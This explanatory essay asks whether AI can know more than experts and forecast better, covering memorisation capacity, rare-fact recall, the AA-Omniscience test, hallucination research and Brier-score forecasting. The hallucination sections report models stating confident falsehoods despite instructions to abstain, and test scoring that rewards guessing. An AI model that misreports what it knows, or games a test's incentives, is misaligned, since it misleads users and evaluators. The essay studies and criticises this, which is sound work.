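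Much of what Hayek's shipper knew has since become data. Ships now broadcast their positions by radio, online exchanges list cargoes, and banks log card payments as they happen. A machine could also ask people directly, for example by sending a million shopkeepers a question every morning. This would probably recover much that nobody has bothered to write down, but people don't always know the answer or give an honest one. A factory manager has a reason to exaggerate how much steel the factory needs if its supplies depend on the answer, but not if it has to buy the steel at the market price.

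People have long disputed whether computers could do what Hayek thought planners couldn't. The economist Oskar Lange wrote in 1967 that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, said in 2016 that access to all kinds of data would make the planned economy bigger over the next three decades. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that giant firms already plan on the scale of national economies. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can put workers' local knowledge into a form that a company can own and process centrally, which would favour larger and more centralised firms.

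Walmart, however, plans with prices that it takes from markets outside the firm. Hayek also gave a deeper reply in a 1968 lecture, where he called competition a discovery procedure because nobody knows which products people will buy, or how cheaply someone could make them, until rival firms have tried. If he was right, a planner who abolished the market would lose some of the data as well as the prices.

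This is less of a problem for a forecaster than for a planner, because a forecaster can leave the market in place and use its prices, which already reflect some of what the shipper and the factory manager know. But human experts can see the same prices, so prices alone give a machine no advantage over them.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described knowledge that people cannot write down, and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". His examples included recognising a face, which people do without being able to say how, and riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into a curve, which must be a quarter as sharp at twice the speed for the same angle of tilt. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

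Machines can now recognise faces too. They learned from labelled photographs, without anyone having to state the rule. A machine can therefore acquire tacit knowledge from examples of what people do, if someone has recorded them. Until recently there was no archive of physical skill comparable to the web's archive of text, but this is changing. Lorica reports that one robotics company has trained on more than a million hours of human video, and that another group turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into over 18,000 hours of training data for robots. Polanyi's argument is weaker than it looks as a case for a permanent limit on machines, but it still describes many present archives. For example, an experienced nurse may sense from a patient's colour and breathing that he is about to get worse. If the hospital records only his pulse and temperature, a machine with every file in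 the hospital doesn't have the nurse's evidence.

### Data that only an experiment can supply

No archive contains the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament, and he could not have learned from reading which one would last longest if nobody had measured it. Villalobos and colleagues expect that learning from interactions with the real world, possibly including experiments, "will probably become necessary at some point" if AI models are to surpass human knowledge of the world.

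*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the main limit on any intelligence. It treats the board game Go as a misleading exception. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience in days because it could produce nearly unlimited data by playing against itself. This worked because the rules of Go are completely known. A program that simulates a cell or a country can generate just as many results, but they are only as accurate as the simulation.

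Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a middle position. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five factors that could hold back even an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields:

- The outside world has its own speed, as Pinker also argued, and each experiment often depends on the one before.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.
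- Some systems are inherently complex or chaotic.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some experiments and slow down others.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei thinks AI could produce new data as well as analyse what biologists give it. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them and invents better instruments. Over time, he argues, intelligence finds ways around most of the other factors that limit progress. He cites CRISPR as evidence. Scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

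The CRISPR example shows that records can contain the makings of a discovery long before anyone notices. But an AI that had noticed in 1990 would have had only a promising idea, and would still have needed a laboratory to turn it into a working method. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, suggested a way around the need for experiments when Lee interviewed him. A smarter designer could choose a structure that works whatever the unknown quantities turn out to be, much as toy bricks click together without anyone measuring them. This is plausible for inventors, who can choose what to build, but forecasters don't choose the events they are asked about. If the question is whether a new drug will succeed in its trial, the decisive experiment is the trial itself, so the forecast has to be made before the result is known.

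### How much a few bits can do

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people exaggerate how much data a good reasoner needs. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern aimed at Earth, delivering one bit (a single yes or no) per second. After about a month and a half, the 4,194,304 bits received turn out to form a grid. More grids follow at ten-year intervals. A civilisation with thousands of Einsteins works out much of the physics of another universe from these few pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently.

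Thirty bits of information are enough to single out one hypothesis among a billion equally likely ones. A yes-or-no observation provides one bit if it rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, so thirty such observations can distinguish between 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, hypotheses.

No source of evidence can be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability with each yes-or-no answer. If the chance of a "yes" is *p*, a "yes" eliminates the hypotheses that predicted "no", which carry a probability of 1 − *p*, and a "no" eliminates the others, which carry *p*. The expected probability eliminated is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. Yudkowsky accepts this limit but points out that it still allows a reasoner to learn a great deal from little data. If a computer program could state the laws of physics in a kilobyte, it would be 8,000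 bits long, while a single webcam image can contain millions of bits.

But those bits have to be relevant to the question. As titotal remarks, a 400-megapixel photograph of a dark room taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than a low-quality one. Unreliable bits also carry much less information than reliable ones. If each bit matches the truth only 90% of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits of information, and a reasoner needs at least 57 of them to get as much information as 30 reliable bits provide. At 51% the number rises to about 104,000, and that assumes their errors are independent. Video frames are far from independent, so once 20 frames have shown an apple falling at a constant acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing.

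More seriously, several theories may fit the same frames. By the ordinary rules of probability, the odds between theories *A* and *B* after seeing data *D* are

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)].

If both theories give the data the same probability, the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, however many bits *D* contains. Newton's theory and general relativity give nearly the same probability to the data when the only data is a falling apple. Over a fall of one metre, their predictions differ by roughly a nanometre, about a millionth of the width that one pixel of a typical webcam covers, and a tiny change in the assumed strength of gravity would hide even that difference.

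Titotal argues that the frames would not favour Newton's law of gravity either. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, their attraction would move each by about a nanometre in ten seconds (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller), and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. A reasoner who had seen nothing else might sooner guess that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

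The spaceship explanation is relevant because Einstein began from the thought that gravity and acceleration feel the same. A superintelligence that considered it might well think of general relativity too, which is all that Yudkowsky claims. But thinking of a theory takes no data. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could list every theory that a program can express before observing anything, and would need data to choose among them.

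In the story, two theories survive years of scrutiny after the first grid, which contains four million bits. In one theory the grid is a picture of a five-dimensional space, and in the other it encodes a kind of computer program. The theories imply different contents for the next grid, so its first 128 bits are enough to decide between them. The civilisation had plenty of intelligence, but it still had to wait ten years for that observation.

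A real AI would have access to more than a webcam. It could read centuries of measurements, including those of Mercury's orbit, which fit Einstein's theory of gravity better than Newton's. *The Einstein Test*, published in 2026, proposes a way to measure how much a machine can learn from such records. Experts would secretly choose a historical breakthrough, give an AI system everything known before it and nothing later, and see whether the system could make the discovery. A success would support Yudkowsky's view that people leave much of their evidence unused.

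A forecaster needs particular facts as well as general laws. A few thousand bits might identify the laws, because laws can be short, but particular facts usually take more bits to describe. Suppose that each of a million lorries has a 1% chance of breaking down tomorrow, independently of the others. It takes about 81,000 bits on average to specify which ones will break down, and no reasoner can work that out from thirty bits. A machine could need fewer than 81,000 only if the breakdowns followed from something simpler, such as a faulty part that all the failing lorries share, and someone had recorded which lorries have that part.

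## Whether one system can know more than all human experts together

A machine that has read most of the public web has not necessarily kept it. If it has, the claim that it knows more than people do could still mean any of four things:

- It knows more than any one person.
- It knows more than the best expert in each field about that expert's own subject.
- It knows more than the sum of what experts know, as if someone had copied the contents of every expert's head into one archive.
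- It knows more than experts who work together through laboratories, firms and markets, and who in this way find out things that none of them knew before.

Language models already know more than any one person, at least if we count only published facts. The same model can answer professional questions about tax law, Python libraries and the arteries of the pelvis, and hardly anyone has mastered all three. This is enough to support Hinton's claim about chatbots. The other three comparisons are harder to settle because they depend on how much a model can store, which facts it loses, and whether it infers what follows from the facts it keeps.

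### What a trillion parameters can hold

A language model stores what it learns in its weights, or parameters, so its memory is limited. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured that limit using facts about invented people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and a city of work determined by the employer. A model could not work out the random facts, so it had to store them, and the researchers could calculate how much information they contained. For example, there were 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. The birthplace, university, subject and employer together take another 31 bits.

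After long training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. That is enough to store the biographical facts, not counting names, of more than 40 billion imaginary people, about five times the world's population.

Real knowledge is harder to count. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words without the overlaps, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They did not measure this, but if they are right, a model with 7 billion parameters could store all of it, and a model with a trillion could store over 140 times as much. At the same density, and assuming 100,000 words per book, the world's 130 million books would contain about 9 trillion bits, enough to fill 4.4 trillion parameters. The true figure is probably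 lower, because books repeat one another.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and calculated how many fewer bits were needed to describe the strings with the model than without it. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The two figures probably differ because memorizing part of a string is easier than attaching a fact to the right name. The study's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the trillion-parameter estimate assumes that the same rate holds at almost 700 times that size.

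AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates it from how many obscure facts each model can recall, calibrated on 93 models of known size. It puts several leading models at the equivalent of 2 to 5 trillion parameters. These estimates could be off by a factor of about three in either direction, and the paper is a preprint by a single author at an AI company. If they are even roughly right, the largest models already have about as much room as the world's books would need, so lack of space alone wouldn't prevent one system from holding most of what experts have published.

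### Why rare facts go first

But models don't fill that space with expert knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different wordings. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. When the training text contained seven parts junk to one part useful text, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell to a twentieth. Allen-Zhu and Li then began every useful document with a marker, such as the name of the website it came from. The models learned by themselves which sources to remember, and the loss shrank from a factor of twenty to a factor of two.

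Models learn rare facts less well because training rewards them for predicting the next word. Remembering the capital of France helps with that on a great many pages, while remembering the year a certain provincial bridge opened may help on only one. A model that can't store everything therefore does better by storing the common facts. Morris and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained models on ordinary text. The models memorised particular passages until they reached their capacity, then memorised less and learned more general patterns. One recent model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store less than 0.002 bits per training token.

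Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, showed the effect on real facts. For each of thousands of quiz questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. A model with 176 billion parameters answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions were not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the questions, and its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents.

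They extrapolated from the models of 2022 to estimate that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well from memory. Today's models can recall much more than those did. For three years, Li and a few colleagues have asked each new model about Hackergame, a Chinese university's annual hacking contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from multiple years.

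Most of this progress seems to come from size. On Li's test of 1,400 obscure facts, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points, while a later release date adds nothing he could detect after accounting for size. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores by 2.3 points on average. It didn't help on the rarest facts, which makes sense because nobody can deduce, for example, the year a bridge opened. The best models scored between 22% and 28% on those facts, partly by guessing. These scores are low in part because the rarest group consists of questions that one of the strongest models had failed.

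Search removes much of the problem, because a model that can look things up needs only one good page to find a fact that was too rare for it to learn in training. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a model received a relevant document, its accuracy depended much less on how often the fact had appeared in training. The search systems still did slightly worse on facts that few documents mentioned.

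### The AA-Omniscience test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, is the most direct test of how much models know from memory. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong.

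The models may not search or use any other tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model abstains on *a* questions, its score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A model that is always right scores 100, one that is always wrong scores −100, and one that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0. Jackson and colleagues also report the accuracy, *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), and the hallucination rate, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and admissions that the model doesn't know.

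The results in November 2025 were poor. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (in its "high" setting) shared the top accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing to answer every question.

On 1 November 2026, the best accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 68% (Claude Fable 5.1), the best index was 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) and the lowest hallucination rate among the leaders was 4% (Gemini 4 Argon). These scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the company had revised the question set. But the revision lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy, so the rise in the best accuracy from 39% a year earlier to 68% probably understates the progress.

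In the table, "about" marks error rates calculated from the published figures for some of the leading models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | about 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

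Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but when it did not know an answer it usually gave a wrong one, despite instructions to abstain. On a hundred such questions, it would give about nine more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but it must have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly, since otherwise its index would have put it among the top three. Knowing a lot and recognizing what one doesn't know are therefore separate abilities, and developers can evidently improve both.

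### How the models compare with experts

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field would know the answer to. If they succeeded, a panel with experts from every field would answer nearly all of them, compared with 68% for the best model. The model would then still know less from memory than the experts combined. However, the test's designers selected questions that models tend to get wrong, so the gap would be smaller on an unbiased sample of expert knowledge.

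Letting a model search should close most of this gap, since every answer comes from a published source, but search only helps someone who knows what to look for. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the test, gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP" and clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that has never heard of it may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. People have the same difficulty. According to Artificial Analysis, skilled people from other fields scored only 34% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, even with full access to the web, while people with doctorates in the right field scored 65%.

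OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its model o1 had outscored experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of exam questions in the experts' own subjects. Beating typical experts on an exam doesn't show that a model knows more than the best expert in each field. Exams test settled knowledge, while much of what a leading researcher knows is unsettled or unpublished, such as which famous result nobody has managed to repeat. Models also know little about narrow specialties. Li asked models for the research area of little-known computer scientists and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with each. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't do this reliably for people whose work had between 10 and 50 citations, though all of those people could have answered the question about themselves.

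Broadly, models now have wider knowledge than any individual and answer textbook questions better than most specialists, but the best specialists are still ahead in their own narrow areas. No model holds everything experts collectively know in its weights, though a model with search can look up the published part, one question at a time.

### Why models make things up

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood stated by a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper offers separate explanations for why models learn to hallucinate and why they keep doing it.

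Models first learn it when they learn to predict text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a model that has learned how people write about birthdays, but not this person's date, will produce a sentence of the right form with some date in it. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this by turning the model into a judge. Show it a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and let it accept those to which it gives a high enough probability. If the judge is wrong on a share *m* of the statements, then the share of errors in the text the model itself produces is at least

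2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures one way in which the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text, and training tends to make it small. For a birthday that was never in the training text, the judge can only toss a coin, so *m* is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The model's error rate on such birthdays must then be close to 100%, unless δ is large.

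This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. It also implies, as a rule of thumb, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule draws on an old statistical result that the share of things someone has seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

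The theorem concerns models at this early stage. Developers then train them further, partly to stop them making things up, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain to the way people score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, a guess that is right with probability *q* earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). On the Omniscience Index *L* is 1, so a model should answer only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold would be 75%.

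Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added evidence for this in the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. In another experiment, four leading models answered every question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the improvement. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that a model can abstain when a guess isn't worth the risk.

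Most of the research was done at OpenAI, which sells language models and so has an interest in blaming other people's tests. The explanation is still a good one. It predicts that models will hallucinate less once developers have a reason to care about it. The fall to 4% at the bottom of the AA-Omniscience table fits that prediction, although nobody has shown that changes in scoring caused it. *Why language models hallucinate* correctly distinguishes accuracy, which will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, from hallucinations, which are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. In principle, a model could always admit when it doesn't know something, even if there were a great deal it didn't know.

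### Undiscovered public knowledge

Besides facts that some expert already knows, a system that had read everything might know things that no expert does, because the evidence is split between two sources and nobody has read both.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. One group of medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other changes. Another group reported that patients with Raynaud's can have unusually viscous blood, and that changes like those might help them. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found that their findings were logically connected,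 but that no citations linked them. Anyone who had read both groups could have concluded that fish oil might help, but nobody seems to have published this before he did.

Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested the idea by giving 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil and cooling their hands. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time before an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group after six weeks. Among the patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson wrote in a letter that the trial supported his main point. It did, but a trial this small can't show much more than that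 the idea was worth pursuing.

*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) reviews seven such cases over ten years. In another, Swanson found eleven indirect links between migraine and magnesium deficiency, and more than a dozen research groups later reported evidence for the connection. Swanson and Smalheiser also wrote a program that listed the words shared by the titles of two groups of articles. An expert still had to decide which shared words were meaningful, and the result was always a hypothesis that needed testing.

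They explain that such gaps are common because scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into specialties, each small enough for one person to follow, while the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the literature. The medical database they used held 8 million records, which can be paired in 32 trillion ways. If only one pair in a billion held a useful connection, there would be 32,000 discoveries to make.

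The best argument that a single well-read model could know more than the sum of what experts know is that it could combine facts scattered among them. A thousand specialists who never talk to each other can't do this, whereas one model has all their facts in the same set of weights. But a model can have all the facts without combining them.

### Patel's question

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, asked Dario Amodei in 2023 why language models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had memorised an enormous part of what people have written. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that a cure described in one article could treat a disease described in another.

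One answer is that nothing in a model's training makes it look for such connections. It learns to predict articles on fish oil and articles on Raynaud's, but it gets no reward for comparing them. Once trained, it responds to the questions people ask, and anyone who asked whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's would already have had Swanson's idea. Search doesn't solve this either, because a search also needs a question. A developer could instead have a model work through pairs of findings, but with 32 trillion pairs it would need good judgement about which to examine, and it would produce far more plausible hypotheses than laboratories could test. On this view, Patel had found a correctable fault in how people used the models rather than a limit on what the models could know.

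By the autumn of 2026 his premise no longer held in mathematics. The AI solution to an Erdős problem that Hinton described is close to what Patel was asking for. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have had little time to examine the rest, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without such a proof could contain errors. It also reported that one of the most striking claims, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects, had not gone through the standard procedure. The computer-checked proofs are much harder to doubt, but Lean can't check whether a theorem is important, or whether its formal statement means what the manuscript says it means.

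The evidence from biology is weaker. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then questioned how much credit Claude deserved, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is correct, the case may show only that a model can help people who are already close to an answer. It does not show that a model found something in the public record that everyone else had missed.

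The two fields differ as one would expect, because a proof needs no experiment. In biology, a model can at most do what Swanson did, and then someone has to run the trial.

### Institutions as a superintelligence

That division of labour is typical of how experts know things together. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, thinks it already deserves to be called superintelligence, a name people reserve for future machines. In *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the Harvard Gazette's account of his November 2025 talk, he says that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". He added markets in a lecture the following month, which the Columbia Data Science Institute summarised. He concluded that engineers should build AI into these systems rather than as a rival to them.

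Weyl's example is *kaizen*, a Japanese method of factory management. No car maker can teach every worker everything about the car, so managers choose the information about the whole process that each worker most needs, and the workers use it to improve their own step. Together, the workers and managers then know how to build a better car than any one of them could design. Weyl also stresses common knowledge, meaning that each person knows a fact, knows that the others know it, knows that they know this too, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't realise that the others see it too until a child laughs. The laugh adds no fact about the emperor, but it lets the crowd act on what they know. A machine that stored every fact in every head would not give people this ability unless it also told them what the others knew.

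If Weyl is right, a machine that knew as much as all experts put together would still have to outperform institutions, which are more capable than the sum of their experts. But "superintelligence" is a generous word for them, because a corporation can do what no employee can while nobody in it is able to find out what its employees collectively know. Swanson's cases also count against Weyl. Both halves of the fish-oil argument were in print, and medical research had journals, libraries and conferences to bring them together, but it took an outsider to notice the connection. Institutions are good at producing and testing knowledge but often poor at finding what they already have, and a model that has read everything could be most useful to them in finding it.

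Nobody has shown that an AI system knows more than experts working together, and it is hard to see how a general test could be fair, because models learn from what institutions publish and experts now consult the models. An expert panel that can use the best available model will do worse than that model only if it rejects correct answers or adds errors of its own. Forecasting allows a clearer comparison, because a model and a market can each give a probability for the same event, and the outcome shows which was closer.

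## When more information makes forecasts better, and when it does not

Extra knowledge can help a forecaster tell apart events that used to look alike, but it can also lead the forecaster to state probabilities that are too extreme. The Brier score combines both effects in one number, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them.

### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose someone makes *N* forecasts but uses only a few different probabilities. Let *p*ₖ be one of these probabilities, *n*ₖ the number of events that receive it, and *r*ₖ the share of those events that happen. Let *r* be the share of all *N* events that happen. Then

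Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero if events happen as often as the forecaster says. The second, the resolution, measures how far the groups' actual rates lie from the overall average. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The last term, the uncertainty, equals the score of someone who always forecasts the overall average. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that the forecaster cannot control this term.

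Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. Forecaster A knows only this average and says 30% every time. Forecaster B sorts the events into two groups of 50, and correctly gives the events in one group a 10% chance and those in the other a 50% chance. Forecaster C sorts them the same way but says 0% and 80%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
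| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Five of the events that C called impossible happen, and each adds 1 point to C's score. In the other group, 25 events happen and add 0.04 each, while 25 don't and add 0.64 each. The total is 22 points over 100 events, or 0.22 per event. C knows much more about the events than A and still does worse. In general, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, a forecaster beats the average only if the resolution is larger than the calibration error.

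C's mistake is easier to correct than A's ignorance. Anyone who has C's record can replace 0% with 10% and 80% with 50%, which makes C as accurate as B if future events resemble past ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who says 0% for everything that happens and 100% for everything that doesn't. The forecaster gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, but also has the highest possible resolution, and would be perfect if someone reversed every forecast. Developers can correct a machine in this way if it has made enough forecasts, so poor calibration alone is a weak reason to doubt that knowledgeable machines could predict well.

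New information improves resolution by splitting groups. Suppose B learns something that divides the 50% group into 25 events with a rate of 20% and 25 with a rate of 80%. The resolution rises from 0.04 to 0.085, and the score falls from 0.17 to 0.125. Splitting a group can never lower the resolution, because the rates of its parts are, on average, at least as far from the overall rate as the group's own rate was. If B could keep splitting until each group contained only events that happen or only events that don't, the score would be zero. Usually the obtainable information runs out first. The score that even the best possible forecaster would still have is the irreducible error. It can be far below the uncertainty term, which depends only on how common the events are.

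However, B also has to estimate the rate in each new group, usually from past cases. If the true rate is *r* and B uses *m* cases, chance alone adds *r*(1 − *r*)/*m* to the score on average. Suppose B splits the 50% group by something irrelevant, such as the day of the week, and estimates each day's rate from five past cases. This adds an average of 0.05 to the score for those 50 events, which raises B's overall score from 0.17 to about 0.195, so B loses more than half of its advantage over A. With 500 past cases for each day of the week, the increase would be negligible.

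More facts about each case help only if there are enough cases to learn what the facts mean. The best argument for Hinton's doctor with 100 million patients is that the doctor could divide them into a million groups and still have a hundred patients in each. The argument is much weaker for forecasting politics, because the United States has held only 60 presidential elections and reading more archives would not add to that number.

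### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected payoff. The proof is short. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that someone gives to observing *x*, and let *E*(*a* | *x*) be the payoff they expect from action *a* if they observe *x*. Someone who acts without looking has to choose one action for all cases, and the best one gives

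max over *a* of Σ *P*(*x*) *E*(*a* | *x*).

Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each observation, and expects

Σ *P*(*x*) × [max over *a* of *E*(*a* | *x*)].

A person can expect to do at least as well by looking before they decide as by deciding without looking, because they can always ignore what they saw and do what they would have done anyway.

Suppose an event with a 30% chance would cost someone $100, and protection against it costs $40. Without further information, they should not buy protection, and they expect to lose $30. If they can find out for free whether the event belongs to B's 10% group or B's 50% group, they will go unprotected in the first case and buy protection in the second. They expect to lose $10 or $40, which averages $25, so the information is worth $5. If protection cost $60, they would not buy it in either case, so the information would be worth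 nothing, though it would do no harm.

A forecast is also an action, and its payoff is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes an event has probability *p*, and forecasts *p*, expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*). B expects 0.21 before sorting the events. After sorting them, B expects 0.09 for one group and 0.25 for the other, which average 0.17. B is less certain about the second group than before, but the theorem guarantees only that the average will not get worse. The expected improvement of 0.04 is the resolution, so for an ideal forecaster, Good's theorem amounts to the fact that resolution cannot be negative. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves the general result in a similar way. In any decision, a graph of the best expected payoff against the decision-maker's beliefs never bends downwards, so spreading those beliefs out around their old average cannot lower the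 average payoff.

The proof does not require the reasoner to be human. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for an agent that acts on a history of observations. It shows that adding observations to a set never makes the set less valuable, but only if the agent always chooses the best action given what it has observed. Real forecasters, human or artificial, do not meet several of the theorem's assumptions.

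The most important assumption is that the reasoner has a correct model of the world. The probabilities in the proof are the reasoner's own, so the theorem shows only that reasoners *expect* looking not to make their forecasts worse. C believed the figures of 0% and 80%, so expected a score of 0.08, but got 0.22. The demon's junior apprentice, who forecast the fish pond with a slightly wrong law, failed in the same way.

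The theorem also assumes that using information takes no time or other resources. A person who has an hour to make a forecast and spends it reading fifty articles has no time left to think about them. A machine reads much faster, but irrelevant documents still take up computing time and space in its input.

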